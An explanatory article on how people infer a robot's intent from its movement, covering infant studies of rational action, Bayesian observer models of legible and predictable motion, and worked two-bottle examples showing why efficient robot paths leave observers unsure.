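# How people and robots read each other's actions, and why robots are poor at signalling intent through movement

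## How people and robots read each other's actions

Human–robot interaction is the branch of robotics that deals with robots working near or with people. People watch a robot move, predict what it is about to do, and adjust their own behaviour by stepping aside, holding back or reaching for something else. The robot likewise needs to infer what people want so that it can plan around what they will do next. Both rely mainly on movement to make these predictions, but a robot that simply moves efficiently often gives people little indication of what it is about to do.

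Suppose a robot arm and a person are clearing a table. Two bottles remain, close together, and the arm begins to reach for one. The person has perhaps a second to decide which bottle to leave for it. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) uses table clearing as its running example because the person and the robot share the task at close range, so somebody is always watching and interpreting the robot's motion.

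A person watching a robot wants to know its *intent*, meaning whichever part of its plans matters to the observer, such as the object it will take, the place it is heading for or the side on which it will pass. The robot can announce its intent with an *explicit signal*, which is a light, sound, text or spoken phrase whose only purpose is to inform. It can also use *implicit communication*, which conveys information through task actions themselves, such as a reach or a change of course. Even a robot designed without lights or a voice has to move, and people will draw conclusions from its movement whether or not anybody planned for them to.

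### The principle of rational action

On one well-supported account, observers infer a movement's purpose by asking what the movement would be good for. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, call the underlying rule the principle of rational action. Under this principle, a goal explains an action if, and only if, the observer sees the action as the most justifiable way to reach that goal within the constraints of reality. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, argue that one-year-olds already make this judgement, which relates the action, the end state and the physical situation.

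Their evidence comes from how long infants look at events, since infants tend to look longer at those they did not expect. In the original experiment, infants repeatedly watched a small circle approach a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. The experimenters then removed the rectangle, so the jump no longer made sense. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer when the small circle repeated its familiar jump than when it went straight to the large circle, even though they had never seen it take the straight path.

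Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, ran three experiments to rule out simpler explanations of that result. Infants might know only that things travel in straight lines when nothing is in the way, or they might have learned during the experiment that this particular circle was efficient. In the first experiment, 20 six-month-olds saw a ball clear tall barriers with jumps that matched the height of each barrier. The ball then crossed a very low barrier, either with a low jump that was new to the infants or with a high one they had seen before. They looked at the high jump for 16.24 seconds on average and at the low one for 11.35. Both paths were curved, so a rule about straight lines cannot explain the difference. In a later experiment, infants expected the more efficient jump even from an agent whose earlier jumps had been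 needless, so they had not learned to expect it from watching that agent.

Efficiency here covers more than distance. In a later chapter, *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely point out that infants also take into account the number of steps in an action, and that they do not always prefer a short route if it means squeezing through a narrow gap. They add that an observer can judge efficiency from the present and future state of the world, without crediting the agent with a mind. This matters a good deal for machines, because a person at the table can understand the arm's movement by seeing that it would be a sensible way to reach the bottle, without thinking that the arm *wants* it.

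In 2005, Kamewari and colleagues tested whether infants of six and a half months extend the principle to robots. The scoping review *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants and toddlers* reports that the infants identified the goal of a humanoid robot moving towards a destination and took account of whether its path was the most efficient one. They did not do the same for a featureless box. In *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, Csibra (2008) had a box vary its approach slightly each time, always within the range of efficient paths, and infants of the same age did attribute a goal to it. Csibra concluded that variable behaviour is the most important behavioural cue that an agent is goal-directed, and that the agent does not need particular features, such as a human-like body.

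An industrial arm that repeats one path to the millimetre lacks that cue, although adults may not need it: most adults will happily describe the jumping circle as wanting to reach the other one. With older infants, Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues used eye tracking on thirty 17-month-olds and found that they looked ahead to the target of a humanoid robot's reach just as they did for a human's. (Thirty infants are too few to show that the two are equal, only that no large difference turned up.)

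The extension has limits. The scoping review covers only 29 articles, few of which compared the robot with a human or another machine. Twelve-month-olds follow a robot's gaze but, unlike with a person, do not expect to find an object where it is looking. So the evidence is better for people reading a robot's path than for reading its eyes. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review, cites several experiments in which inefficient movement may have kept infants of 7 to 12 months from seeing a goal at all. A robot that moves oddly could suggest the wrong bottle or, if adults respond like these infants, not appear to be reaching for anything.

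### From action to goal, and from goal to action

The person at the table can reason in two directions. If she sees the arm swing to the right, she can infer that it is reaching for the right-hand bottle. If she already knows that it will take that bottle, she can infer how it will move and keep her hand out of its way. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, call these "action-to-goal" and "goal-to-action" inference. Dragan and Srinivasa base their account of robot motion on this distinction. They call motion legible when it helps an observer infer the goal from the action, and predictable when it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect.

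In everyday life, people guess what someone is trying to do, use that guess to predict the person's next movement, and then confirm or revise the guess when they see the movement. Csibra and Gergely give the example of watching a friend who seems to be making coffee. You expect her to reach for the coffee, but she reaches for the tea bags, so you change your mind about what she is making.

Neither inference has a unique answer. There are countless ways to bring a bottle from a table to a sink, so knowing the goal is not enough to predict the movement. Inferring the goal from the movement is also ambiguous, since an arm travelling forward over the table might be reaching for either bottle or for the crumbs between them. Mathematicians call this kind of task an inverse problem, and an observer can solve one only by assuming something that the evidence does not contain. Csibra and Gergely compare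 different assumptions an observer could make. One is that an action will lead to whatever it has led to before, which works for routines but is useless to someone meeting the robot for the first time. Another is that the agent is built like the observer, who can then work out what they would be doing if they moved the same way. This works well between people but fails for a machine with different joints. The assumption of efficiency requires neither past experience with the agent nor a similar body, so it is the natural one for a newcomer to make about a robot.

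However, judging whether a movement is efficient requires knowing what the agent can do and what stands in its way, and Csibra and Gergely note that an observer who lacks this knowledge may attribute the wrong goal. This mistake is easy to make with robots. Suppose a robot arm reaching for the right-hand bottle first swings left because its elbow would otherwise hit a chair. This is the most efficient path available to the robot, but a person who has not thought about the elbow sees the arm swing left and concludes that it is reaching for the left-hand bottle. Her conclusion depends on what she assumes the arm is minimising, regardless of what the robot's planner actually minimises.

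### How a belief changes

Observers are seldom certain, so researchers define a *belief* as the set of probabilities that a person or robot assigns to the other's possible intentions or preferences. To revise a belief using Bayes' rule after seeing a movement, the observer multiplies the previous probability of each intention by the probability of that movement if the intention were the true one, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

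At the start, the person doesn't know which bottle the arm will take, so she gives each a probability of 50%. The arm then drifts a little to the right. She thinks an arm going for the right-hand bottle would move this way 60% of the time, and an arm going for the left-hand bottle 20% of the time. (These figures are invented for illustration.) Multiplying each figure by the starting probability gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for the right and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the left. The total is 0.40, and 0.30 is three quarters of that, so her belief that the arm will take the right-hand bottle rises from 50% to 75%. If the arm keeps drifting the same way and she judges the new movement by the same two figures, her belief rises to 90%.

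How much a movement changes the odds depends only on the ratio between the two figures. A movement that is three times as likely under one goal as under the other triples the odds of that goal, and a movement that is equally likely under both leaves the belief unchanged, however long it goes on. The resulting belief also depends on the starting point. If she had begun 80% sure that the arm was going for the left-hand bottle, because that bottle was empty and the arm had so far taken only empties, the first drift to the right would have left her only 43% sure of the right-hand one, so she would still have favoured the wrong bottle.

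The principle of rational action provides the probabilities that the rule needs. The more wasteful a movement would be as a way to reach a given goal, the less probable it is under that goal. Dragan and Srinivasa turn this idea into a formula that a robot can compute, and they offer it as one way to model the observer. The model is good enough for the robot's purposes if people's judgements change roughly as the rule predicts, whether or not they calculate probabilities in their heads.

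### Two agents with hidden parameters

So far the robot has acted and the person has watched. At a real table she acts too, and the arm has to interpret her. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, puts both sides into one formulation. In the traditional one a robot chooses actions that maximise its reward, a number scoring how well things are going by its own standards, and people enter the problem as obstacles that happen to move. Dragan replaces this with a game for two players. The robot takes actions $u_R$ and the person takes actions $u_H$. Each has a reward:

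$$r_R(x, u_R, u_H; \theta_R) \qquad\qquad r_H(x, u_R, u_H; \theta_H)$$

Here $x$ is the current state of the world, the robot and the person. Both actions appear in both rewards because where the person puts her hand affects how well the arm's reach turns out, and vice versa. The two rewards may differ. The parameters $\theta_R$ and $\theta_H$ represent the private information of the robot and the person. $\theta_R$ might record which bottle the arm is trying to reach, or how it weighs speed against keeping its distance, while $\theta_H$ might record how hurried the person is. Neither player necessarily knows the other's parameters, and each has to infer them from the other's actions.

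Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the person gains 1 point if she and the arm take different bottles and loses 1 if they collide over the same one. Waiting to watch the arm is worth 0.2 to her if she is in a hurry and 0.7 if she has plenty of time. Before the arm moves, she is as likely to lose a point as to gain one whichever bottle she reaches for. Reaching is therefore worth 0 on average, so she waits whether or not she is in a hurry.

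As the robot's arm drifts to the right, she becomes 75% confident that it is going for the right-hand bottle. Reaching for the left-hand bottle earns her 1 if she is right and loses her 1 if she is wrong, so it is now worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average. That is better than waiting if she is in a hurry and worse if she is not, and in this case she reaches for it.

The robot's planner started with a 50% probability that she was in a hurry. People do not always choose the best action, so suppose a hurried person would reach at this moment 80% of the time and an unhurried one 20% of the time. By the same rule as before, her reach raises the robot's belief that she is in a hurry to 80%. A hurried partner will commit to an action at the first glimpse of a movement, so the start of the arm's next reach should point her to the right object. That reach changes her belief again, she acts on it, and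 the robot learns more about her from her action.

The person and the robot each work from a model of the other, and either model can be wrong. Dragan's notation therefore separates the robot's actual reward from the person's estimate of it. The arm that swung wide to spare its elbow scored high on its actual reward but low on the reward the person assumed it had, and she based her belief on that assumption.

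Solving the full game exactly is computationally intractable, so Dragan and her collaborators use approximations that leave out part of the reasoning the person and robot do about each other. Some assume that the person already knows the robot's plan and so doesn't need to infer it from the robot's movement. Others drop that assumption and let the robot choose actions for their effect on what the person believes.

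## Modelling what a person concludes from a robot's movement

A robot that chooses actions for their effect on a person's belief needs to predict that effect before it moves. It can do so with an *observer model*, a mathematical model of how a person updates their belief on seeing the robot act. The model can calculate this update with Bayes' rule, but that requires the probability of each movement under each goal, and the 60% and 20% for the drifting arm were made up. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) proposed a way to calculate these probabilities for any path the arm might take. Dragan and Srinivasa developed the method in more detail a year later.

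### From cost to belief

The calculation starts with an *expected cost*, written $C$, which assigns a number to every path the robot could take. The person assumes the robot is trying to keep this number low. If she expects the hand to go straight to its target, $C$ can be the length of the path. If she also expects it to keep clear of the glasses on the table, $C$ is higher for paths that pass near them.

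An observer who applied the principle of rational action strictly would think only the cheapest path possible and give every other path a probability of zero. In practice nobody is astonished when a hand strays a centimetre from the direct line. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore allow for costlier paths but make them exponentially less likely:

$$P(\xi) \propto \exp(-C[\xi])$$

Here $\xi$ is a path. One extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely, and five extra units make it about 150 times less likely. Such an agent is *noisily rational*. It chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability, but doesn't always choose the best one. The exponential comes from the principle of maximum entropy. If you know only the average cost of an agent's paths, this formula adds the fewest further assumptions.

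The person at the table has to make up her mind before the path is complete. She has seen the hand go from its start $S$ to some point $Q$, and it could continue from there in countless ways. To find how probable this beginning is if the goal is $G$, take all the paths from $S$ to $G$, weight each by its probability, and work out what share of the total begins in the way she saw:

$$P(\xi_{S\to Q}\mid G)=\frac{\exp(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}])\int \exp(-C[\xi_{Q\to G}])}{\int \exp(-C[\xi_{S\to G}])}$$

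The upper integral runs over every way of getting from $Q$ to the goal, and the lower one over every way of getting there from the start. (The formula assumes that the cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its parts, so the part already travelled can stand outside the integral.)

Computing these integrals is hard, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate them. Cheap paths contribute far more to each integral than expensive ones, and a standard technique called Laplace's method replaces the whole integral with a constant times the contribution of the cheapest path. It works best when $C$ is quadratic, meaning that the cost grows with the square of the deviation from the cheapest path. The lowest expected cost of reaching $G$ from a given point is the *cost-to-go*, $V_G$. With this replacement, and leaving out constants, the probability becomes

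$$P(\xi_{S\to Q}\mid G)\approx \exp\big(-(C[\xi_{S\to Q}]+V_G(Q)-V_G(S))\big)$$

The expression in the inner brackets is the cost of the detour. It equals the cost of the hand's movement so far, plus the lowest possible cost of the rest of the trip, minus the lowest possible cost of the whole trip. It is zero if the hand has followed the lowest-cost path to $G$ so far.

When this goes into Bayes' rule with the prior probability $P(G)$, the cost already spent, $C[\xi_{S\to Q}]$, cancels because it is the same whichever goal the hand is heading for:

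$$P(G\mid \xi_{S\to Q})=\frac{P(G)\,\exp\big(V_G(S)-V_G(Q)\big)}{\sum_{G'}P(G')\,\exp\big(V_{G'}(S)-V_{G'}(Q)\big)}$$

The difference $V_G(S)-V_G(Q)$ measures progress, or how much easier it has become to reach $G$ since the movement began. The person favours whichever goal the hand has made the most progress towards, after allowing for what she believed beforehand. Dragan and Srinivasa note that these earlier beliefs can include what she thinks the robot can do. If one bottle looks too heavy for the arm, she may doubt from the start that the arm will go for it.

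### Two bottles and a straight path

Suppose the hand starts at (0, 0), with one bottle at (−3, 10) and the other at (3, 10). One unit is ten centimetres, so the bottles are 60 centimetres apart and about a metre from the hand. The expected cost is path length, and the person thinks both bottles are equally likely. Path length is not quadratic, so the formula is a convenient model here, not a close approximation to the integrals. Each bottle is 10.44 units from the start, and the hand travels in a straight line to the one on the right.

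A fifth of the way along, the hand is at (0.6, 2). It is 8.35 units from the right-hand bottle and 8.77 from the left-hand one, so it has made 0.42 units more progress towards the right-hand bottle. Since $e^{0.42}$ is about 1.52, the odds are 1.52 to 1 in favour of the right-hand bottle, a probability of 0.60.

| Share of the path covered | Progress towards the right-hand bottle | Progress towards the left-hand bottle | Probability of the right-hand bottle |
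|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One fifth | 2.09 | 1.67 | 0.60 |
| Half | 5.22 | 3.71 | 0.82 |
| Three quarters | 7.83 | 4.63 | 0.96 |

A straight line is the shortest path to the right-hand bottle, but when the robot's hand has covered a fifth of it, the person is only 60% sure of the goal, because moving forward also brings the hand closer to the other bottle. A path that curved out to the right would make her confident sooner.

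These probabilities depend on the unit of length. If you measure the same table in centimetres, the difference in progress after a fifth of the path is 4.2 instead of 0.42, and the formula makes the person more than 98% sure, even though the movement is the same. The scale of $C$ determines how strongly the person expects efficiency. It cannot be worked out from geometry alone, so setting it requires finding out how quickly real people become sure.

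### Comparing the model with people's judgements

Psychologists had already compared a similar model with people's judgements. A planner takes a goal and works out actions. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that an observer does the reverse, working out from the actions which goal would have led a roughly rational planner to choose them. Dragan and Srinivasa place their own model in this tradition. In Baker and colleagues' version, a parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the observer expects the agent to choose the best action. It plays the same role as the unit of length in the two-bottle example, and the researchers fitted its value to people's answers.

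Sixteen people watched animations of a small circle moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals, A, B or C. The experimenters told them that the circles were intelligent aliens. Each of the 99 animations paused partway so that participants could rate how likely each goal was. Many of the animations differed from each other in only one feature. In one pair, the circle went around a wall. When the wall was solid, people thought A and B were about equally likely, since anyone heading for either would have had to go around. When the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B, people who saw the same movement thought B was much less likely. The progress formula can reproduce this inference. The gap shortens the best route from the start to B, so going around the wall counts as less progress towards B.

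Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the model that differed in what the observer assumes about the agent's goals. The version in which the agent pursues one fixed goal correlated with people's ratings at 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. Allowing the agent to change its goal along the way raised the correlation to 0.97. However, a crude rule based only on the latest move, in which the goal is whatever the agent has just moved towards, reached 0.96.

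The crude rule did so well because the versions made similar predictions for most of the animations. It failed when the latest moves were ambiguous but the whole path was not. In some of these cases, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B because the circle had earlier passed up the short cut, while the crude rule made the two about equally likely. So the evidence that people take the whole path into account comes from a small part of the experiment, although the researchers designed that part to test this.

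In a second experiment, another 16 people watched a longer path and then judged what the agent had in mind at an earlier moment. The fixed-goal version fell to 0.57, while the changing-goal version stayed at 0.95. Dragan and Srinivasa's observer also assumes one fixed goal. That assumption should do little harm if the arm heads for one bottle throughout. If the arm changes course halfway, whether to reach for the other bottle or to make room for its elbow, a person may conclude that its goal has changed and give less weight to its earlier movement. The fixed-goal formula, however, still counts progress from the original starting point.

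### A dot, a robot and a human reach for the same object

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model with 432 people recruited online, who watched slowed-down videos of a character reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The character was a simulated point robot (a dot moving in two dimensions), a two-armed mobile robot named HERB, or a human whose head was cropped out so that nobody could follow the eyes. Each character took two paths to the same object. According to the model, one path was more predictable and the other, which bent away from the competing object, was more legible. HERB's two videos had the same timing, elbow position and finger movements.

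One group of participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored 0, and a right one scored more the earlier it came. Someone guessing at random moments would have averaged 2.5. Participants averaged 6.75 on the paths that were more legible according to the model, and 5.73 on the others. The difference was statistically significant but small, with the type of path explaining about 2% of the variation in scores (η² = .02). The advantage was clear for the point robot and HERB but weaker for the human. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people have such firm expectations about human movement that even a slightly odd reach makes them hesitate.

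The other group, who knew the goal in advance, imagined the path they expected, drew it, watched the video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched. On average, they rated the paths that were predictable according to the model 0.8 points higher, again with an η² of .02. This difference appeared for the point robot and the human but not for HERB. Participants drew straight lines for the point robot and the human, but for HERB some drew straight lines and others drew something closer to the supposedly less predictable path.

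The researchers then asked five people with no technical background what they expected HERB to do, and each gave a different answer. One expected the hand to come round from the right, because it was so big that it would otherwise knock over the other object. A second expected the same, but because they thought a robot would be more careful than a person. A third thought HERB would move one joint at a time and trace two straight segments. A fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and the last thought it would push against the other object for support.

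All five were reasoning about what would be sensible for a machine like HERB, which fits the principle of rational action quite well. They disagreed about what HERB could do and what it should avoid, so each had a different $C$. Five interviews cannot show how common each expectation is, but they explain why a single cost function, borrowed from the geometry of a dot, failed to predict the path people expected. Dragan and Srinivasa list finding the right $C$ for each observer as a main unsolved problem. HERB's legible path still helped people guess the goal despite this failure, perhaps because leaning away from the wrong object is informative under most of the costs people might have in mind.

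### Observers who are inattentive, unmoved or suspicious

So far the person has watched every movement and revised her belief after each one. People who share a room with a robot also answer messages and carry trays. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, represent inattention with a number $\lambda$, which divides the cost before it enters the exponential:

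$$P(G\mid \xi)\propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,C(\xi,G)\right)$$

Here $C(\xi,G)$ is the cost of reaching $G$ by way of the movement seen so far. Researchers often call a parameter like $\lambda$ a temperature. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the person becomes certain of whichever goal gives the movement the lowest cost. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, her belief stays spread evenly over the goals whatever the robot does. The table for the two-bottle example uses $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 2$, her belief halfway along the path would be 0.68 instead of 0.82.

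Mathematically, $\lambda$ is the reciprocal of $\beta$, but Baker and colleagues use $\beta$ for how erratic the observer thinks the agent is, while Goyal and colleagues use $\lambda$ for how little attention the observer is paying. A single number cannot show whether a person is watching closely but expects the robot to wander, or is barely watching.

It also describes only one kind of inattention. Suppose the person reads her phone during the first half of the reach and then looks up. If she remembers where the hand started, she can see how far it has moved and become 82% sure at once. With a higher temperature, the model would instead predict that she draws weak conclusions throughout the reach. Goyal and colleagues found that pedestrians who were listening to a recording still moved more smoothly around a robot with legible motion, but they did not estimate $\lambda$ from people's behaviour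 and left the effect of different values to future work.

Some people may not revise their beliefs at all. The best recent evidence concerns AI assistants, not robots. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each of 7,200 trials, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was correct. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future. In 67.3% of trials, the rating did not change.

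Biswas and colleagues compared the changes in people's reports with the changes Bayes' rule predicts. A slope of 1 would mean that reports changed as much as the rule predicts. The slope was 0.494 across all included trials, so people appeared to learn about half as much as they should. But among only the reports that changed, the slope was 0.949. Reports were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person had expected.

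The researchers warn against reading this as proof that people either ignore evidence or handle it almost perfectly. Someone whose confidence rises from 70% to 71% may well leave the slider where it was, and selecting only the reports that moved tends to raise the slope. Beliefs about an assistant's accuracy may also work differently from beliefs about where a hand is going, which a person has to form within a second. But the study does show how an average can mislead anyone fitting an observer model. If two of every three people watching the arm stay at 50% when it is halfway, and the third rises to 82%, their average is 61%. A modeller who fitted $\lambda$ to that average would get about 3.5, which describes an observer who responds weakly to everything, unlike any of the three people.

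The model fails in a different way when the robot moves so strangely that people stop asking which bottle it is reaching for. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that observers may then conclude that the robot has malfunctioned or is doing something else, so their planner limits how far a path can depart from what people expect. The model misses this because the cost of the movement so far cancels out in the derivation. Suppose the hand makes a pointless loop that adds six units to its path, then arrives at the halfway point of the straight line. The loop is equally wasteful whichever bottle is the goal, so the formula still gives the right-hand bottle a probability of 0.82, although a person who had watched the loop would probably wonder whether the arm was working properly.

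One remedy is to add the possibility that the robot is doing something else. In an example with invented numbers, "something else" has a prior probability of 5%, and the remaining 95% is divided equally between the bottles. A malfunctioning arm is assumed to be equally likely to make any movement, with a likelihood of 0.05 on a scale where a movement with no detour scores 1. If the hand has come straight to the halfway point, the probability of "something else" falls below 1%. If it has made the loop, that probability rises to about 63%, and the probability of the right-hand bottle falls to 30%. The path already taken no longer cancels out of the calculation, because a detour counts against both bottles but not against a malfunction. The drawback is that somebody has to decide how a malfunctioning robot moves.

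People describe a robot's goals in more varied ways than a single extra category could cover. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) asked people what they thought a robot was trying to do while it was still learning its task. Some thought it was trying to perform the task well, for example by pushing a box quickly. Others thought it wanted to learn about its surroundings, and one was "not sure this robot has any idea of a goal in mind". A list of possible goals that contained only two bottles would have left out the last two answers.

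### Learning the observer from data

Since nobody knows the right $C$ in advance, researchers can instead show people the beginnings of many movements, record which goal they guess, and train a model to predict the guesses. *SLOT-V* (2022) learns only the observer model in this way and passes it to an ordinary motion planner. Other systems learn the robot's whole way of moving, so they need retraining, and often new data, when the surroundings change. With *SLOT-V*, the planner can work out a path for a new arrangement of objects and use the learned observer model to evaluate it.

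*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a more recent shift towards observer models trained on examples and towards reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a robot improves by trial and error, here with a legibility score as its reward. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) suggests using people's demonstrations and feedback to estimate the movement they expect. For HERB, this could mean asking people to guide the arm along the path they had in mind, then looking for a cost function that fits that path. Hand-written models are still in use. The planner in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses an existing one, which predicts that the robot is heading for whichever goal its path would reach most efficiently.

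Whoever collects the training data has to ask people what they think the robot will do, not just whether it seems competent. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) presents a model that predicts how people judge a robot's competence and intention while it is moving. The model also suggested alternative behaviour that raised the perceived competence of poorly navigating robots by 83%. Perceived competence is useful to know, but a robot can look competent to someone who has no idea which bottle it will take.

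A learned observer also needs to reproduce people's mistakes. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026), 200 people judged the goals and relationships of animated agents in 100 videos, with 20 people per video. They identified the correct goal 78% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly split the participants into two halves, the halves' average judgements about goals correlated at 0.92, so people tended to agree even where they were wrong. A model trained to find the agents' true goals would not reproduce those shared errors. The researchers' model, SIMPLE, which combines inference about goals with physics, matched people's judgements more closely than the alternatives they tried. However, averaging over groups hides the kind of disagreement that the five people had about HERB.

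### Language models as stand-in observers

Recruiting hundreds of people to watch videos is slow, and a designer may want to compare thousands of paths. The designer could instead describe the scene to a large language model, or show it the video, and ask which bottle a person would expect the robot to take. In 2024 Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati examined whether language models have a theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others) that human–robot interaction could rely on. Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), summarise the finding as being that the models could be useful tools but were not reliable in that role. The models studied are now several generations old.

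Much of the newer evidence concerns surveys, writing tasks and repeats of classic experiments. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reviews large comparisons in which language models recovered some experimental findings and often the direction of an effect. The models were less reliable on the size of effects and on interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Both would matter for an observer model, which has to estimate how sure a person is a fifth of the way along the path, as well as which of two paths is clearer. The surprising result with HERB was an interaction, because the supposedly predictable path matched expectations better for the dot and the human but not for the robot.

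A simulated observer can also be more accurate than the people it stands in for. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) notes that Aher and colleagues found a "hyper-accuracy distortion" when they used language models to reproduce classic experiments, with models giving more accurate answers than people do. If a simulated observer recognises the goal when people are still only 60% sure, the designer will think the movement is clear enough. In their editorial for the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) remark that cognitive scientists treat a bias as evidence of how the mind works, while engineers treat it as an error to correct. Engineers who build simulated observers need to keep human errors in, so that the observer reaches the same conclusions as people.

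Using a language model as the observer also has practical problems. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) cites studies in which the answers depended on the persona given to the model, the phrasing of the prompt, and even the order of the options. A simulated observer is not much use if its answer about the arm changes because the prompt mentions the left-hand bottle first. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) also notes a bias towards positive answers and difficulty in predicting individuals. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found hints of bias and a lack of depth that kept it from simulating them accurately. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and they present their study as a case analysis, not a ruling on simulated participants in general.

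Newer models may do better, but a designer would have to show this for robot movement in particular, by giving people and the model the same half-finished reaches and comparing how their probabilities change over time. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) used a format that could be adapted for this. Its 200 human participants watched videos of an actor and two objects, then chose which of two images was more likely to come next. The researchers also gave example frames from the same videos to models that process both images and text.

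Until someone has made that comparison for the robot in question, it is safer to use language models to prepare the study with people. *UnexpectedParrots* does this with questionnaires. It has simulated participants answer the questions and examines their reasoning for signs that they have understood a question in different ways. For example, a participant who believes that HERB will use one bottle as a prop to reach the other could reasonably name either bottle when asked "Which bottle is the robot going for?"

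## Why efficient robot motion leaves people guessing

A robot with an observer model can predict that a straight reach will leave the person only 60% sure of its goal after a fifth of the path, but a standard motion planner makes no such prediction. It looks for the path that scores best on the robot's own reward, which might depend on path length, effort and distance from obstacles. This traditional approach, which Dragan replaces with a two-player game, leaves the person's belief out of the problem, so no path can score better by changing that belief.

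### A signal costs effort and earns nothing

When the two bottles stand 60 centimetres apart, the hand's straight path to the right-hand one is 10.44 units long. A path that bows out to the right through the point (2.5, 5) is 10.62 units long, just under two centimetres more. The person would be 92% sure of the right-hand bottle when the hand reached that point, according to the formula, compared with 82% halfway along the straight path. A planner that minimises length still picks the straight path, because it doesn't take the person's confidence into account.

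Predicting people's behaviour doesn't necessarily make a robot's intent easier to read. Some of Dragan's approximations predict how a driver will react to a robotic car, but they assume the driver already knows the car's plan, so the planner still assigns no value to signalling it.

Smooth driving can also remove a cue that people rely on. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) examined 23 occasions on which a pedestrian hesitated near a vehicle turning left. Fourteen of the vehicles had human drivers and nine were automated. The automated vehicles tended to hold a steadier speed through the junction. In several cases, the pedestrian began to slow down as the automated vehicle entered the junction, and kept slowing although the vehicle did nothing sudden. The researchers suggest that these pedestrians saw no braking and concluded that the vehicle was not going to give way. Speed records can't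 confirm what the pedestrians thought, and nine cases are too few to show that automated vehicles cause more hesitation than human drivers do. If the suggestion is right, though, a brief dip in speed would have made the vehicle's intention clear to the pedestrian and delayed the vehicle only a moment.

### Efficient paths to neighbouring goals overlap

Efficient paths are sometimes clear enough, even though the planner doesn't consider how people will read them. In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, even people who watched the less legible paths did much better than random guessing. How clear a path is depends heavily on how far apart the goals are.

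If the bottles are moved to (−1, 10) and (1, 10), they are only 20 centimetres apart, and each is 10.05 units from the start. The hand moves straight towards the right-hand bottle. A fifth of the way along, it is 8.04 units from that bottle and 8.09 from the left-hand one. It has made only 0.05 units more progress towards its real goal than towards the other bottle, so the person gives the right-hand bottle a probability of 0.51. That probability rises to 0.55 halfway along and 0.63 after three quarters of the path. With the bottles 60 centimetres apart, it had reached 0.96 by the same point.

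A rough formula explains the drop. Suppose the goals lie a distance $D$ ahead of the hand and a distance $d$ to either side, with $d$ much smaller than $D$. When the hand has covered a share $s$ of the straight path to one goal, its lead in progress towards that goal is about

$$\frac{2d^2}{D}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}$$

until it gets close to the bottles. Because $d$ is squared, putting the bottles three times closer together divides the evidence by about nine. The second factor is 0.25 after a fifth of the path, 1 at the halfway point and 3 after three quarters, so most of the evidence arrives late. An observer who expected stricter efficiency would be surer in both arrangements, but she too would get only about a ninth as much evidence from the closer pair.

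An obstacle can make the paths to two goals overlap almost completely. If the arm has to go round a tall jug before it can turn towards either bottle, the person learns almost nothing about which bottle it will reach for until the hand has passed the jug. The order of tasks can be ambiguous in the same way. Dragan gives an example in which the most efficient first step makes the second one obvious but leaves two almost equally efficient ways to continue after that.

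### Why the signal does not emerge by itself

In principle, a robot should not need a separate reward for being understood. If the person misreads the arm's motion and reaches for the same bottle, the task takes longer and the robot's reward falls. A robot that solved the whole two-player game would foresee this and bend its path to make its goal clear whenever that was worth the effort.

One obstacle is the amount of computation. If the arm and the person each had ten possible moves at each of ten steps, there would be 10²⁰ combined sequences to consider, even before accounting for what either of them believed. Real arms move continuously, so the true number is infinite.

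Even a solver with unlimited time could find more than one solution to a game. A solution is usually an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. Dragan points out that there will be many of these when the players want different things. In an invented example, two cars reach a junction together. Going first is worth 2 to a driver, letting the other go first is worth 1, both waiting is worth 0, and a collision is worth −10. In one equilibrium the first car goes and the second waits, and in another the second goes and the first waits. In a third, each car goes with a probability of 2/13, about 15%. Going and waiting are then worth the same to each driver, so neither has a reason to change, although both cars end up waiting 72% of the time. A car that had found all three equilibria would still not know which one the other driver had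 in mind.

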